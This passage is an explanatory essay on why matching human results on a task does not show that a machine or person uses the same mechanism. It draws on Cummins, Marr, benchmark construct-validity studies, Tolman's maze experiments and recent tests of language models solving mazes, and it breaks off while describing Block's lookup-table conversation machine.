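# Task performance and underlying capacity: why matching human results does not show the same cognitive mechanism

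## What is the difference between a task and a capacity?

Psychologists, teachers and developers of artificial intelligence set problems and score the answers to find out what a person or a machine can do. They usually want to learn about a more general ability than solving those particular problems. A teacher who sets ten questions on the area of parallelograms, for example, wants to know whether the pupils understand area. A good score is evidence that they do, but pupils can also score well without understanding. Researchers in psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computer science have worked for decades on how to tell the two cases apart.

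Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, used this lesson as an example. *Gestalt Theory (Wertheimer)* describes children learning a standard procedure of drawing perpendicular lines from the corners of the base, which works as long as the figures look regular. When they meet a parallelogram with an odd shape or at an odd angle, the procedure fails and they have to work from the structure of the figure. They can cut it straight across and join the two slanted ends to make a rectangle. A child who had seen this and a child who had only memorised the procedure would have scored the same on the earlier worksheet.

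A *task* is a defined problem with inputs, permitted responses and a scoring rule. For example, a worksheet might show twenty parallelograms, ask for the area of each and give one mark per correct answer. A *capacity* is the general ability the task is meant to draw on, and it should show itself across many tasks. A pupil who grasps area should also be able to find the area of a triangle or work out how much paint a wall needs. *Performance* is what the pupil does on a given occasion, under conditions that include how well they slept. *Competence* is the pupil's underlying knowledge or ability, which performance may reveal, hide or falsely suggest. The *mechanism* is the set of internal parts and steps that produce the answer. Two pupils can do equally well on the worksheet through different mechanisms, just as one person can leave a maze by knowing its layout and another by keeping a hand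 on the wall.

### Why tasks and capacities do not pair off

Adding numbers in one's head draws on more than one ability. Psychologists have studied it by having people calculate while doing a second task, to see which second tasks interfere. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* draws together reviews that point mainly to the central executive, which controls attention, and the phonological loop, a short-term store for the sounds of words. Carrying increases the demand on both. The role of a visual store is less certain.

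People with long training on the abacus do the same sums as others by picturing the beads of a "mental abacus" rather than relying on language, according to *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, a review of research on such people. The psychologist Hatano's group tested three national champions in mental calculation, who could hold much longer strings of digits in memory than other people but did no better with letters or the names of fruit. The sample was tiny, but the contrast matters because repeating digits is a standard test of short-term memory. A psychologist who gave only that test would have mistaken the champions' skill at picturing numbers for an outstanding memory.

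People can do the same task with quite different capacities, and they can use the same capacity for different tasks. The phonological loop, for example, holds a carried digit in mental arithmetic, a telephone number, or a foreign word that a learner has just heard for the first time.

In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (2000) complained that much of experimental psychology goes into discovering and confirming "effects", the regular patterns that appear in laboratory tasks. In the McGurk effect, for instance, people who hear one consonant while watching a mouth form another report something like the consonant the mouth appears to make. Naming that pattern does not explain it. Cummins argued that psychology must first explain capacities, such as the capacity to see depth, learn a language, plan, or work out what somebody else is thinking.

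Cummins illustrates this with two multiplying machines. M1 uses the school method, with one row of working for each digit of the multiplier. M2 adds the same number over and over. Both have the capacity to multiply, but M2 takes twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N, while M1 needs two rows for either and slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit. The timing pattern is a by-product of how M2 works, and nobody would build a theory just to explain it, but it lets an experimenter who can see only questions and answers tell the machines apart. Cummins then adds a third machine, M3, which multiplies and also calculates how long repeated addition would have taken, so that it can time its answers to match. M3 would be hard to tell from M2 by its behaviour, though an experimenter might be able to disable the timer and find the multiplication intact.

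In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) took up Cummins's argument and defined capacity more exactly. They describe it as a more or less reliable ability to turn some input into some output, and argue that a theory of a capacity should begin with a function defined over the whole range of inputs. For multiplication, that function is *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab* for every pair of natural numbers. A task presents only a small sample of those pairs. A machine with a stored table of all products up to 12 × 12 gets full marks on a school quiz but cannot answer 13 × 14.

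Van Rooij and Guest (2026) have since applied the distinction to AI in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They warn against training a network on a laboratory task until it performs as people do and then offering it as a theory of the human ability. They argue that such a network is not even a possible theory of that ability, for two reasons. First, tasks do not map one to one, or in any other straightforward way, onto capacities, so a model of the task does not explain the capacity. Second, even if the mapping were straightforward, a model that handles the laboratory version of a task would not handle situations of real-world complexity.

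Van Rooij and Baggio illustrate what they mean by scale with an animal that has to visit a number of feeding sites and return home, in an order that makes the food worth the travel. Five sites can be visited in 120 orders, few enough for a program to try them all, but twenty sites allow more than two quintillion. As they formalise it, the problem is equivalent to the travelling-salesperson problem, for which every known exact method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of sites. A program that matches the animal on a five-site task by checking every order therefore cannot be a model of how animals forage over a whole valley.

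The argument from mapping is more convincing than the argument from scale. The example of the abacus champions is nearly enough to establish the first. The second is much bolder, because van Rooij and Guest extend it to machine learning in general and conclude that no AI system can realistically reach the breadth of human cognition in the foreseeable future. Hardness results of this kind apply to a problem in its full generality. Van Rooij and Baggio themselves point out that foraging becomes tractable again if the inputs are restricted, for example to a small number of sites or a minimum amount of food at each, and a machine might only need to solve restricted problems, just as an animal does. General-purpose language models already handle far more kinds of problem than any one laboratory task contains. One can accept the distinction between capacities and tasks and still reject the forecast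 about machines.

A capacity is more than success on a large collection of tasks, because any collection is finite and a capacity also covers cases that nobody will ever try. Cummins comes fairly close to equating the two, since he treats a capacity as a complex disposition, of the same family as the solubility of salt. But salt is soluble even if it never meets water. Equating them is more plausible when nobody can specify the capacity in advance. Cummins's example is chess. No single function from positions to moves counts as playing intelligently, because good players choose different moves in the same position and one player may choose differently on different days. For abilities like this, a claim that some task misses the capacity rests partly on a judgement about what the ability includes.

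### Competence and performance

The distinction between a task and a capacity is easy to confuse with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the actual use of it. Ordinary speech is full of false starts, slips and changes of plan, so a recording of it gives only indirect evidence of what the speaker knows. People also avoid some sentences that the rules of English allow, such as Chomsky's example "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Under those rules, it has the same meaning as the easier version with "up" straight after "called". Chomsky attributes the awkwardness of such sentences to factors outside grammar, including the limits of memory.

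Psychologists later carried the distinction well beyond language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives everyday cases. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb; an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin really does lack the knowledge. Both fail, for unlike reasons. Success can mislead as well, Firestone notes, since people and machines may perform alike on different grounds. (What it takes to compare them fairly when a machine fails is a large question of its own.)

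Competence and performance both belong to the person or machine under study. Competence is lasting and hidden, while performance is brief and observable. The examiner sets the task, which exists on paper before anyone attempts it. Suppose a pupil who understands area has a fever and does badly on the worksheet. The worksheet may be excellent, but the pupil's performance doesn't reflect their competence. A healthy pupil who has memorised the procedure without understanding area performs exactly as well as that procedure allows. In this case the problem is that a pupil can complete the worksheet without the capacity the teacher had in mind.

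Chomsky and Cummins also disagree about what underlies behaviour. Cummins's capacities are dispositions, so M1 and M2 both have the capacity to multiply, however they work inside. Chomsky held that dispositions to respond can at best be evidence for the mental reality that linguistics studies. But competence in his sense is not a mechanism either. He insisted that a grammar is not a model of a speaker or hearer, because it describes what they know and leaves open how they build or understand a sentence.

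### What is computed, by which steps, in what physical form

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish a capacity from its mechanism by using three levels of analysis from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at all three. The top level, computation, covers what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The middle level covers the representation, which is the form in which the device holds information, and the algorithm, which is the steps that turn input into output. The lowest level is the physical hardware that carries out those steps.

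Marr's own example was a supermarket cash register, which performs addition. To explain why it adds, he listed what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, returning an item cancels its price, and the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles. Together these conditions define addition, so addition is the right operation. This explanation doesn't depend on how the numbers are written.

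A person can add 48 and 36 on paper or on a Japanese abacus. At the top level the two methods are identical, since both take the pair (48, 36) to 84. At the middle level they differ. On paper the representation is a row of written digits, and the usual algorithm starts on the right. The person adds 8 and 6 to get 14, writes 4 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. On the abacus each rod stands for a digit and holds one bead worth five and four beads worth one, and the user normally starts on the left. The tens rod shows 4, with all its one-beads in use, so to add 3 the user brings in the five-bead and takes away two ones, which leaves 7. On the units rod, 8 plus 6 would go past nine, so the user takes away 4 and adds one to the tens. The rods now show 8 and 4. At the lowest level, one method uses graphite on paper and the other uses beads on rods, and both use a human hand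 and brain.

Marr's levels of analysis constrain each other only loosely. Marr observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm that a cash register carries out with wires and transistors. Similarly, an abacus champion who calculates by picturing the beads uses the abacus's representation without a physical abacus.

A capacity, as van Rooij and Baggio describe it, belongs to Marr's top level, and the mechanism covers the two levels below. A teacher who checks only whether the total is 84 has looked only at the top level. Timing, as with M1 and M2, and mistakes can hint at the lower levels. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry writes 74, while an abacus user who overlooks a five-bead is off by 5 or 50.

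### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a task measures the general capacity that its makers say it measures. The "construct" is the capacity itself, a theoretical quantity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot measure a language model's capability directly, as they can a person's height, and have to infer it from indicators that have their own errors.

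*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three parts of a benchmark, or standard test of AI systems: the phenomenon of interest, the task that represents it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. For the paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured it. The link between task and phenomenon can be weak for mundane reasons. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and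 a benchmark that borrows them reveals little about how a model handles larger numbers.

Researchers often use correlations as evidence of construct validity. Two tests of the same ability should rank people, or models, in much the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check for this pattern. They largely did not find it for reasoning and knowledge, because a reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test as closely as with another reasoning test. They also modelled the agreement between pairs of benchmarks from a selected group. A shared format for answers and scoring predicted agreement better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138).

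Scores on one social bias benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A model may pick John because it stereotypes men as strong or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score does not distinguish these causes.

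These results cast more doubt on the tests' labels than on the idea of separate capacities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on every test. If models with more training both know more and reason better, the two kinds of test will rank them similarly even though knowing and reasoning are different capacities.

A further difficulty arises when the test was built for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the use of human tests on language models to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may well show a number, and if the number is zero nobody concludes that the robot has died. The makers of a psychological test choose its questions and fix the meaning of its scores by studying how a particular human population answers. In the simplest model, the answer to question *i*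 is

*X<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>i</sub>ξ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*

where *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the question responds to that trait, *α<sub>i</sub>* is a baseline and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is noise. To compare scores across two groups one needs *measurement invariance*: members of either group who have the same level of the trait must have the same chances of giving each answer. Researchers can check this by estimating *λ* and the other quantities separately for each group. If they differ, a point on the test does not mean the same thing in both. It is easy to see how that could happen with people and language models. A word problem that a child has to reason through may call up a worked solution from a model's training text.

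A program can easily get a human-looking score on a personality test. Answers typically range from 1 to 5, and about half the questions are worded in the opposite direction, so the scorer has to flip their answers. If a program answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the second 4 becomes a 2, and the average is 3. In one human reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the average scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A program that gives the same answer to every question can therefore get scores typical of a human.

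None of this proves that a machine lacks the trait in question. Sühr and colleagues make this point about personality, arguing that one can only ask whether the model behind the test accounts for a machine's answers as well as it accounts for people's. The score also still measures performance on the test itself. For some purposes, it is enough to know that a system answers nine in ten questions of a law exam correctly.

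### What a neural network is

Anyone who doubts how a cash register reaches its totals can look up the rule for carrying, because an engineer put it there. A deep neural network, the kind of program behind language models and image classifiers, has no such rule to look up. It consists of many simple units in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. The activations of one layer are the input to the next, until the last layer produces an answer, such as the name of an object or a likely next word. *Training* sets the weights, which start out more or less random. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out for each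 weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts it a little in that direction. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. People write this procedure and choose the layout of the layers, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network adds two numbers or picks a word. Those steps exist only in the joint effect of the weights, and nothing records what any one weight is for. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested have between half a billion and 685 billion weights. Cummins wrote in 2000, when networks were tiny by comparison, that one can train a network to do a task without any idea how to do it, and afterwards still have little idea how the network does it, although the network remains much easier to study than a living brain.

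## How can a walker get out of a corn maze without learning its layout?

The steps inside a trained network are hard to read, so it helps to begin with a simpler mechanism. In a corn maze, a walker has to get from the entrance to the exit along paths cut through maize too tall to see over. The walker can do this by following a wall and learn little about the field along the way, even though the task seems to call for spatial navigation, the capacity to learn how places connect and to use that knowledge to choose a route.

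### The rule and why it works

The walker puts their right hand on the wall at the right-hand side of the entrance and keeps it there until they are outside. In a maze made of square cells, this amounts to repeating four instructions in every cell:

1. If the way to the right is open, turn right and step into the next cell.
2. If not, and the way ahead is open, step ahead.
3. If not, and the way to the left is open, turn left and step.
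4. If all three are closed, turn round and step back.

Suppose the entrance and exit are both on the maze's outer edge and no path crosses another by a bridge. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall from the entrance onward follows one continuous surface, in and out of every dead end along it. That surface can end only at the edge of an opening, and the entrance and exit are the only openings. If it ends at the exit, the walker gets out. If it leads back to the other side of the entrance, it encloses everything the walker can reach, so there is no route to the exit. The rule therefore works whenever a route exists. Free-standing walls elsewhere in the maze make no difference, because the hand never touches them.

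Keeping one hand on the wall can fail if the walker starts beside a block of maize that is detached from the rest. If the block is one cell square, with a path all the way round it, a walker who starts with their right hand on it passes through the eight surrounding cells and returns to the first one, facing the same way as before. Nothing has changed, so they repeat the same circuit for ever. The rule can also fail when the goal is inside the maze. If the goal is a picnic table in a courtyard whose hedge does not touch any other hedge, a visitor who comes in from outside may tour the whole field and return to the entrance without finding the table.

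A walker who starts inside the maze can escape without a map by counting turns while following walls. This method is called the Pledge algorithm, after Jon Pledge of Exeter. The walker picks a direction, say north, and walks that way until they hit a wall. They then put their right hand on the wall and follow it, adding one to a total for each right turn and subtracting one for each left turn. They let go only when they face north and the total is zero. A walker who meets the square block from the south turns left (−1), rounds the corner to the right (0), and walks away north. The method leads from any point inside the maze to an exit on the outer edge, but it does not reliably lead to a place within the maze, such as a picnic table in the middle.

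### The cost of a map

A maze of 10 by 10 cells with no loops, in which a walker can reach every cell, has 99 passages. This is because it can be built by starting with one cell and joining on the other 99 one at a time, and each new cell adds exactly one passage, since a second would close a loop. A wall-follower crosses each passage at most once in each direction, so they take at most 198 steps. They only need to store which of four directions they are facing, and that takes 2 bits (two yes-or-no answers). A person in a field doesn't need to store even that, because their body is already facing that way.

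A full map takes much more memory. Each of the 10 rows has 9 boundaries between neighbouring cells, and so does each of the 10 columns, for a total of 180. Recording whether each one is open or walled takes 180 bits, one per boundary. Because the maze has no loops, a more efficient code could use fewer bits, but it would still need well over a hundred.

A planner with the map can find the shortest route by *breadth-first search*. They write 0 in the entrance cell, 1 in every cell one step away, 2 in the unnumbered neighbours of those, and so on until the exit has a number. Then they follow the decreasing numbers from the exit back to the entrance. If the route is 40 steps long, the planner walks 40 steps. A right-hand wall-follower walks the same 40 plus a trip in and out of every side branch on the right of the route, and a left-hand follower does the same for the branches on the left. The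 two followers' steps always add up to 198, because between them they pass along both sides of all 99 passages.

A score that records only whether a walker got out gives the follower and the planner the same full marks. Counting steps helps tell them apart, since followers in this maze average 99 steps across left-hand and right-hand runs. But a single run can still be misleading. If all the side branches are on the left, a right-hand follower with 2 bits of memory walks the same 40 steps as the planner.

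### Changes that separate the two walkers

An experimenter who wants to know which kind of walker they have can change the maze so that the two should behave differently. (This is a simple case of a control experiment.)

| Change | Wall-follower | Planner with a map |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is in a courtyard with a detached wall | Returns to the entrance without finding it | Walks to it |
| A straw bale blocks the usual route, but another is open | Treats the bale as more wall and carries on round | Switches to the shortest route that remains |
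| A new gap in a hedge offers a shortcut | Goes through if the hand leads there, whether or not it saves steps | Goes through if it saves steps |
| The experimenter stops the walker and asks them to point back to the start | Guesses | Points roughly the right way |

The straw bale doesn't stop either walker from getting out, so the experimenter has to record the path as well as the result. Pointing back to the entrance is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. Krishnan and Cowan (2024) explain in *Building a cognitive map through self-motion* that the brain uses signals such as velocity and acceleration to estimate position relative to the starting point, a process called *path integration*. Somebody who does this well could point to the entrance without knowing which corridors connect. A detached wall traps a plain wall-follower who starts beside it, but not one who uses Pledge's method.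 Each test rules out particular alternative explanations, so a new explanation may need a new test.

### Tolman's rats

The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the shortcut test famous. He held that a rat in a maze learns where the food is, and in a 1948 article he called this knowledge a *cognitive map*. Behaviourists of his time held that the rat learns a chain of responses, such as a left turn followed by two right turns. Psychologists usually read Tolman's article as an early move towards explaining behaviour by inner representations, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading imposes later psychology on it.

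*A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes the 1946 experiment, in which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to cross a round table, go down a walled alley and follow a bent path to a food box. After five full runs, the researchers blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Path 6 led straight towards where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 36 per cent took path 6, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Fewer than 10 per cent took either of the two paths beside the blocked alley, which the rats should have preferred if they had only learned a response.

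However, the room's only lamp stood near the food, so a rat could have walked towards it without a map. Tolman's group replied that rats drawn by the lamp would also have chosen paths 5 and 7, on either side of path 6, and few did. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan pointed out in 1947 that rats using a map should also have spread over the neighbouring paths, because the paths looked identical and lay only 10 degrees apart. When they repeated the experiment, no rat took path 6, and 37.5 per cent took a path beside the blocked alley. Nine extra training runs did not produce any shortcuts either.

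A turning habit can also be mistaken for a sense of place. Young and colleagues (1967) put the light inside an enclosed maze, where it could no longer mark the goal, and the rats still favoured the side where the food had been. But the training route had one left turn and two right turns. When the experimenters added a left turn to even out the numbers, the preference disappeared.

People did no better when Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested them in a virtual copy of Tolman's maze. Kim gives the figures for three groups of 20. With a light at the goal, four people took the shortcut, more than took any other path. With even lighting and no marker at the goal, only one person took the shortcut, and seven took a path beside the blocked alley.

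In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and people. Only 17 per cent of the experiments showed shortcutting. In 32 per cent the subjects favoured paths next to the one they had trained on, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. Tolman's result is unlikely to be luck alone, since about 19 rats took a path that only three would have taken if they had chosen at random. But so many experiments have failed to repeat the result that it is poor evidence for a map.

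Rodents may still have mental maps. Tolman had other evidence for them, including rats that explored a maze without reward and then quickly found the shortest way to food placed there later. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* (Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues, 2024) reports that mice can take shortcuts using signals from their own movement. Krishnan and Cowan add in a commentary that the starting point and the goal must stay in a fixed relation to each other. Similarly, hardly anyone would conclude from Wilson and Wilson's experiment that people cannot form a mental map of a place.

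### People and mice in equivalent mazes

Few experiments have compared people with another species on the same maze. The mouse data for one such comparison come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Mice had free access for a night to a dark labyrinth with 63 forks and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and all ten found the port in less than 2,000 seconds. Their early trips from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of steps, where a step is a move from one junction to the next. After about ten drinks, they regularly took the shortest route, which was six steps. Late in the night, about three quarters of their trips followed that route, and the fastest took two seconds.

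Wall-following cannot explain this, because a fixed rule produces the same detours no matter how much the animal practices. A scent trail could explain it, so after four mice had learned the way, the experimenters rotated the maze by 180 degrees so that any scent would lead to the dead end opposite the port. Three of the mice went to the correct port on their first entry, and the fourth visited the wrong end once before finding it. Visits to the wrong end nearly doubled for an hour or more after the rotation, but the mice still went to the port five times as often.

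A mouse could make six perfect turns without a map by memorising them as a list, which takes about 10 bits with three options at each junction. But the mice also learned to reach the water directly from many other places in the maze, where a list that starts at the entrance wouldn't help. This is better evidence that they learned something richer than a list, though a mouse could also do it without a map if it had learned which way to turn at each junction and could tell the junctions apart.

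When the mice explored, however, they seem to have used very little knowledge of the layout. Rosenberg and colleagues found that local turning rules, which require no memory of the places already visited, largely explain how the mice searched. Caltech's *Mice Can Learn Much Faster Than Previously Thought* describes two such rules: the mice strongly preferred to keep moving forward, and they tended to alternate left and right turns. The same mouse can thus search a maze by simple rules and return to the water using something it has learned, so it may have more than one way of finding its way.

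*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later compared people with the mice. The researchers turned the labyrinth into a video game in which players could see only a tile and a half ahead, to match a mouse in the dark. Seventeen people played for money, which they collected alternately at the reward and back at the entrance. They averaged 16.4 rewards in an hour in the maze, compared with 18.6 for the mice. Five of the 17 people and three of the ten mice showed a "sudden insight", after which they navigated more efficiently.

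Some of the people followed walls and none of the mice did, so the score alone does not show that both species have the same ability. Questionnaires afterwards showed that these people already knew wall-following as a trick for solving mazes. Wall-following slowed them down because it took them into dead ends they could have learned to skip. Their rewards are evidence that they knew something about mazes in general, but weak evidence of whether they had learned this one, so human scores need the same scrutiny as machine scores.

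Guimarães and colleagues also found that both species got home faster than they had reached the reward, even on their first visit. People took 6.4 minutes on the way in and 1.8 on the way out; mice took 8.1 and 4.5. The researchers suggest that people kept track of where home was while they explored. They may be right, but the shape of the maze also favours the return trip. In a labyrinth of this shape, a walker with no memory who chooses at random at every junction, and turns back on reaching the entrance, needs on average about 1,290 steps to get from the entrance to the reward and only about 490 to get back. The way in would therefore take more than two and a half times as long as the way out, which is a bigger difference than the mice showed but a smaller one than the people did.

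The same study tested a small neural network that learned from rewards by trial and error, and o1-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. When the two agents could perceive only what was directly in front, behind, left and right, neither collected any rewards. With coordinates and a heading added, the small network learned the best route after 100,000 steps, and o1-mini collected a few rewards in 600 steps. The four instructions for wall-following need only the local information with which both agents failed. Given enough steps, following those instructions with only that information would have collected more rewards than either agent did, but this would not be evidence of a better grasp of space.

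### Language models in mazes

The first maze tests of language models described the mazes in words. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) described sets of connected rooms, some containing money, to GPT-4 and other models of the time. They then moved the money, blocked a door or added a shortcut. GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one room away, but 0.55 when it was three rooms away and about 0.55 on most questions about shortcuts and detours. Where rooms formed tight clusters with few links between them, it invented doors and went round in loops, even though it could correctly list which rooms were connected. The researchers suspected that the successes came from routes already spelled out in the question. That explanation fits less well with GPT-4 solving one kind of shortcut problem every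 time when the prompt asked for step-by-step working.

Another way to test for a map is to present the same maze in different formats. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mazes as a list of every pair of connected cells and as a grid of characters marking walls and open spaces. Asked to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 per cent of the 5 by 5 mazes as lists but only 34 per cent as grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 78 to 26 per cent and DeepSeek-Chat from 74 to 30, while GPT-5 mini scored about 30 on both. Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not form a robust picture of the maze and rely on methods that depend on the format.

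The drop shows that success on the lists doesn't carry over to the grids, but it doesn't show why. A list states the connections explicitly, whereas a model given a grid has to work them out before it can plan. People would probably show the opposite gap, since a drawing is much easier for them than a list of number pairs, and nobody would take that as proof that they can't navigate. Without the instruction to reason step by step, Gemini also did better on the grids, solving 34 per cent of them and only 8 per cent of the lists.

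Results from stronger models make the broad conclusion harder to defend. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested models on images of mazes, mostly between 5 by 5 and 13 by 13 cells, and accepted only shortest routes. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, solved 96 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, solved 31 as images but 90 as character grids, so its main difficulty was reading the images. The models in the earlier study had failed with this kind of text format. The two studies used different mazes and prompts, but character grids are evidently not a barrier to language models in general.

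In its visible reasoning, Claude copied the image into rows of text, tried a path, backed up when it hit a wall, and tried another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when instructed not to. The evidence that GPT-5.5 worked this way is less direct. It solved only 15 mazes with its reasoning switched off, and used about 2,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per solved maze at the setting where it solved 96. It got only four of ten 20-by-20-cell mazes right, and three of those four had no route. Two of its failures occurred because it reached the output length limit.

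Rodríguez Salgado infers that high accuracy is no sign of human-like spatial understanding, since a person traces such a maze by eye in seconds. The study timed no people, but the methods probably do differ, though not in the way the two walkers in the corn maze do. Unlike the walker who keeps a hand on the wall, a model that writes out the whole grid and searches it for the shortest path is using the layout, as the planner does with breadth-first search. Its method may still be slow and unlike a person's.

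## Why do equal results leave the mechanism open?

People who trace a small maze by eye and a language model that searches a written-out grid can both give the shortest route. An observer who saw only their answers might reason like this:

1. People do this task by mechanism M.
2. The machine does this task.
3. Therefore the machine uses mechanism M.

The argument is invalid. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because neither premise rules out doing the task without M. Adding the premise that anything that does the task uses M would make the argument valid, but that premise needs its own evidence. It is false for getting out of a corn maze, which can be done by following a wall or by planning a route with a map.

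Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found much the same reasoning in research that compares neural networks with brains. They write *P* for "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain data" and *Q* for "the model does what humans do". Researchers often report *P* and conclude *Q*, as if they knew that *P* implies *Q*. That form of argument is valid, so the fault lies in the assumed implication. Researchers have better reason to believe that *Q* implies *P*, because a model that does what people do should produce data like theirs. But if all they know is that *Q* implies *P*, inferring *Q* from *P* is a mistake called *affirming the consequent*. A teacher makes the same mistake by reasoning that because pupils who understand area get full marks, a pupil who got full marks must understand area.

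Guest and Martin also point out that hardly anyone applies the assumed implication consistently. If *P* implied *Q*, a model that did not do what people do could not match their data. Yet some networks that sort ordinary photographs much as people do will label a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture that no human can see. Researchers who find this usually conclude that the network needs different training or a different design, but they do not give up the claim that it matches people on ordinary photographs.

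Matching brain data also leaves the mechanism open. A recording of brain activity is one more thing for a theory of the mechanism to explain, and a model can match it for the wrong reasons. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary paper by Meijer (2021), which reported that the activity of neurons in the mouse brain correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency. Two quantities that both drift slowly over time will often correlate by accident.

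### One function, many mechanisms

Equal results do not show that two systems share a mechanism, because different mechanisms can carry out the same function. This is called *multiple realisability*. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Taking the clockwork one apart reveals nothing about how the other works. Someone who assumed that they work the same way because they look alike might wrongly conclude that the microchip clock needs winding.

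Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by different mechanisms. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) apply this familiar example to Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for crediting a machine with the competence that explains a human result merely because the machine gets the same result.

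A single pair of clocks that show the same time but work differently is enough to show that we can't infer the same mechanism from equal results. It does not show that mechanisms usually differ when results agree. Two clocks from the same production line also show the same time, and they have the same mechanism. Guest and Martin accept that a model might turn out to be exactly like human cognition, but they object to concluding this from matching results alone.

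Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on how much detail one includes. Guest and Martin give the example of modern processors, which predict the instructions a program will need next and carry them out in advance. A programmer who knows every line of the code therefore does not know exactly what the hardware does, and two computers can run the same program while their hardware does different things. Da Pelo and colleagues cite Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1945 remark that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. If every physical detail had to match, no model would qualify.

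Philosophers of science have tried to specify how closely a model must match the real mechanism to count as an explanation. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes Craver and Kaplan's criterion that a model explains something only if its parts map onto the parts of the real mechanism. Cao and Yamins later loosened this to allow for abstraction, so the model's internal structure need not be identical to its target's. A claim that a machine works as people do should therefore state which level of description it is about. In debates about AI, that is usually Marr's middle level, the representation and the algorithm.

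### Predicting the tides

A model can also predict a phenomenon very well without explaining it. Van Rooij and Guest borrow an example from Cummins in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. People could predict the tides long before they could explain them by the moon's gravity, and sailors still use tide tables, which list the height of the water for each date and time. The tables are accurate, but they don't explain why the tides happen. We could use the theory of gravity, but not a tide table, to work out how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away.

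Van Rooij and Guest extend the point to a huge table of what people do in various situations, and to compressed versions of such a table that estimate the missing entries. They count neural networks and large language models among these. The tide table example shows that accurate prediction is not enough for explanation, but it is less clear that a network is relevantly similar to a tide table. A printed table gives the height of the water by lookup alone, while a network has many intermediate steps, some of which might correspond to the causes of what it predicts. Accurate predictions are possible whether or not they do, so one would have to look inside the network to find out.

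### A machine that converses from a table

The most extreme example of a look-up table in this debate is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It was meant to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite, though enormous, number of different conversations in an hour. A team of programmers picks out all those in which the second speaker's replies make sense and stores them on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

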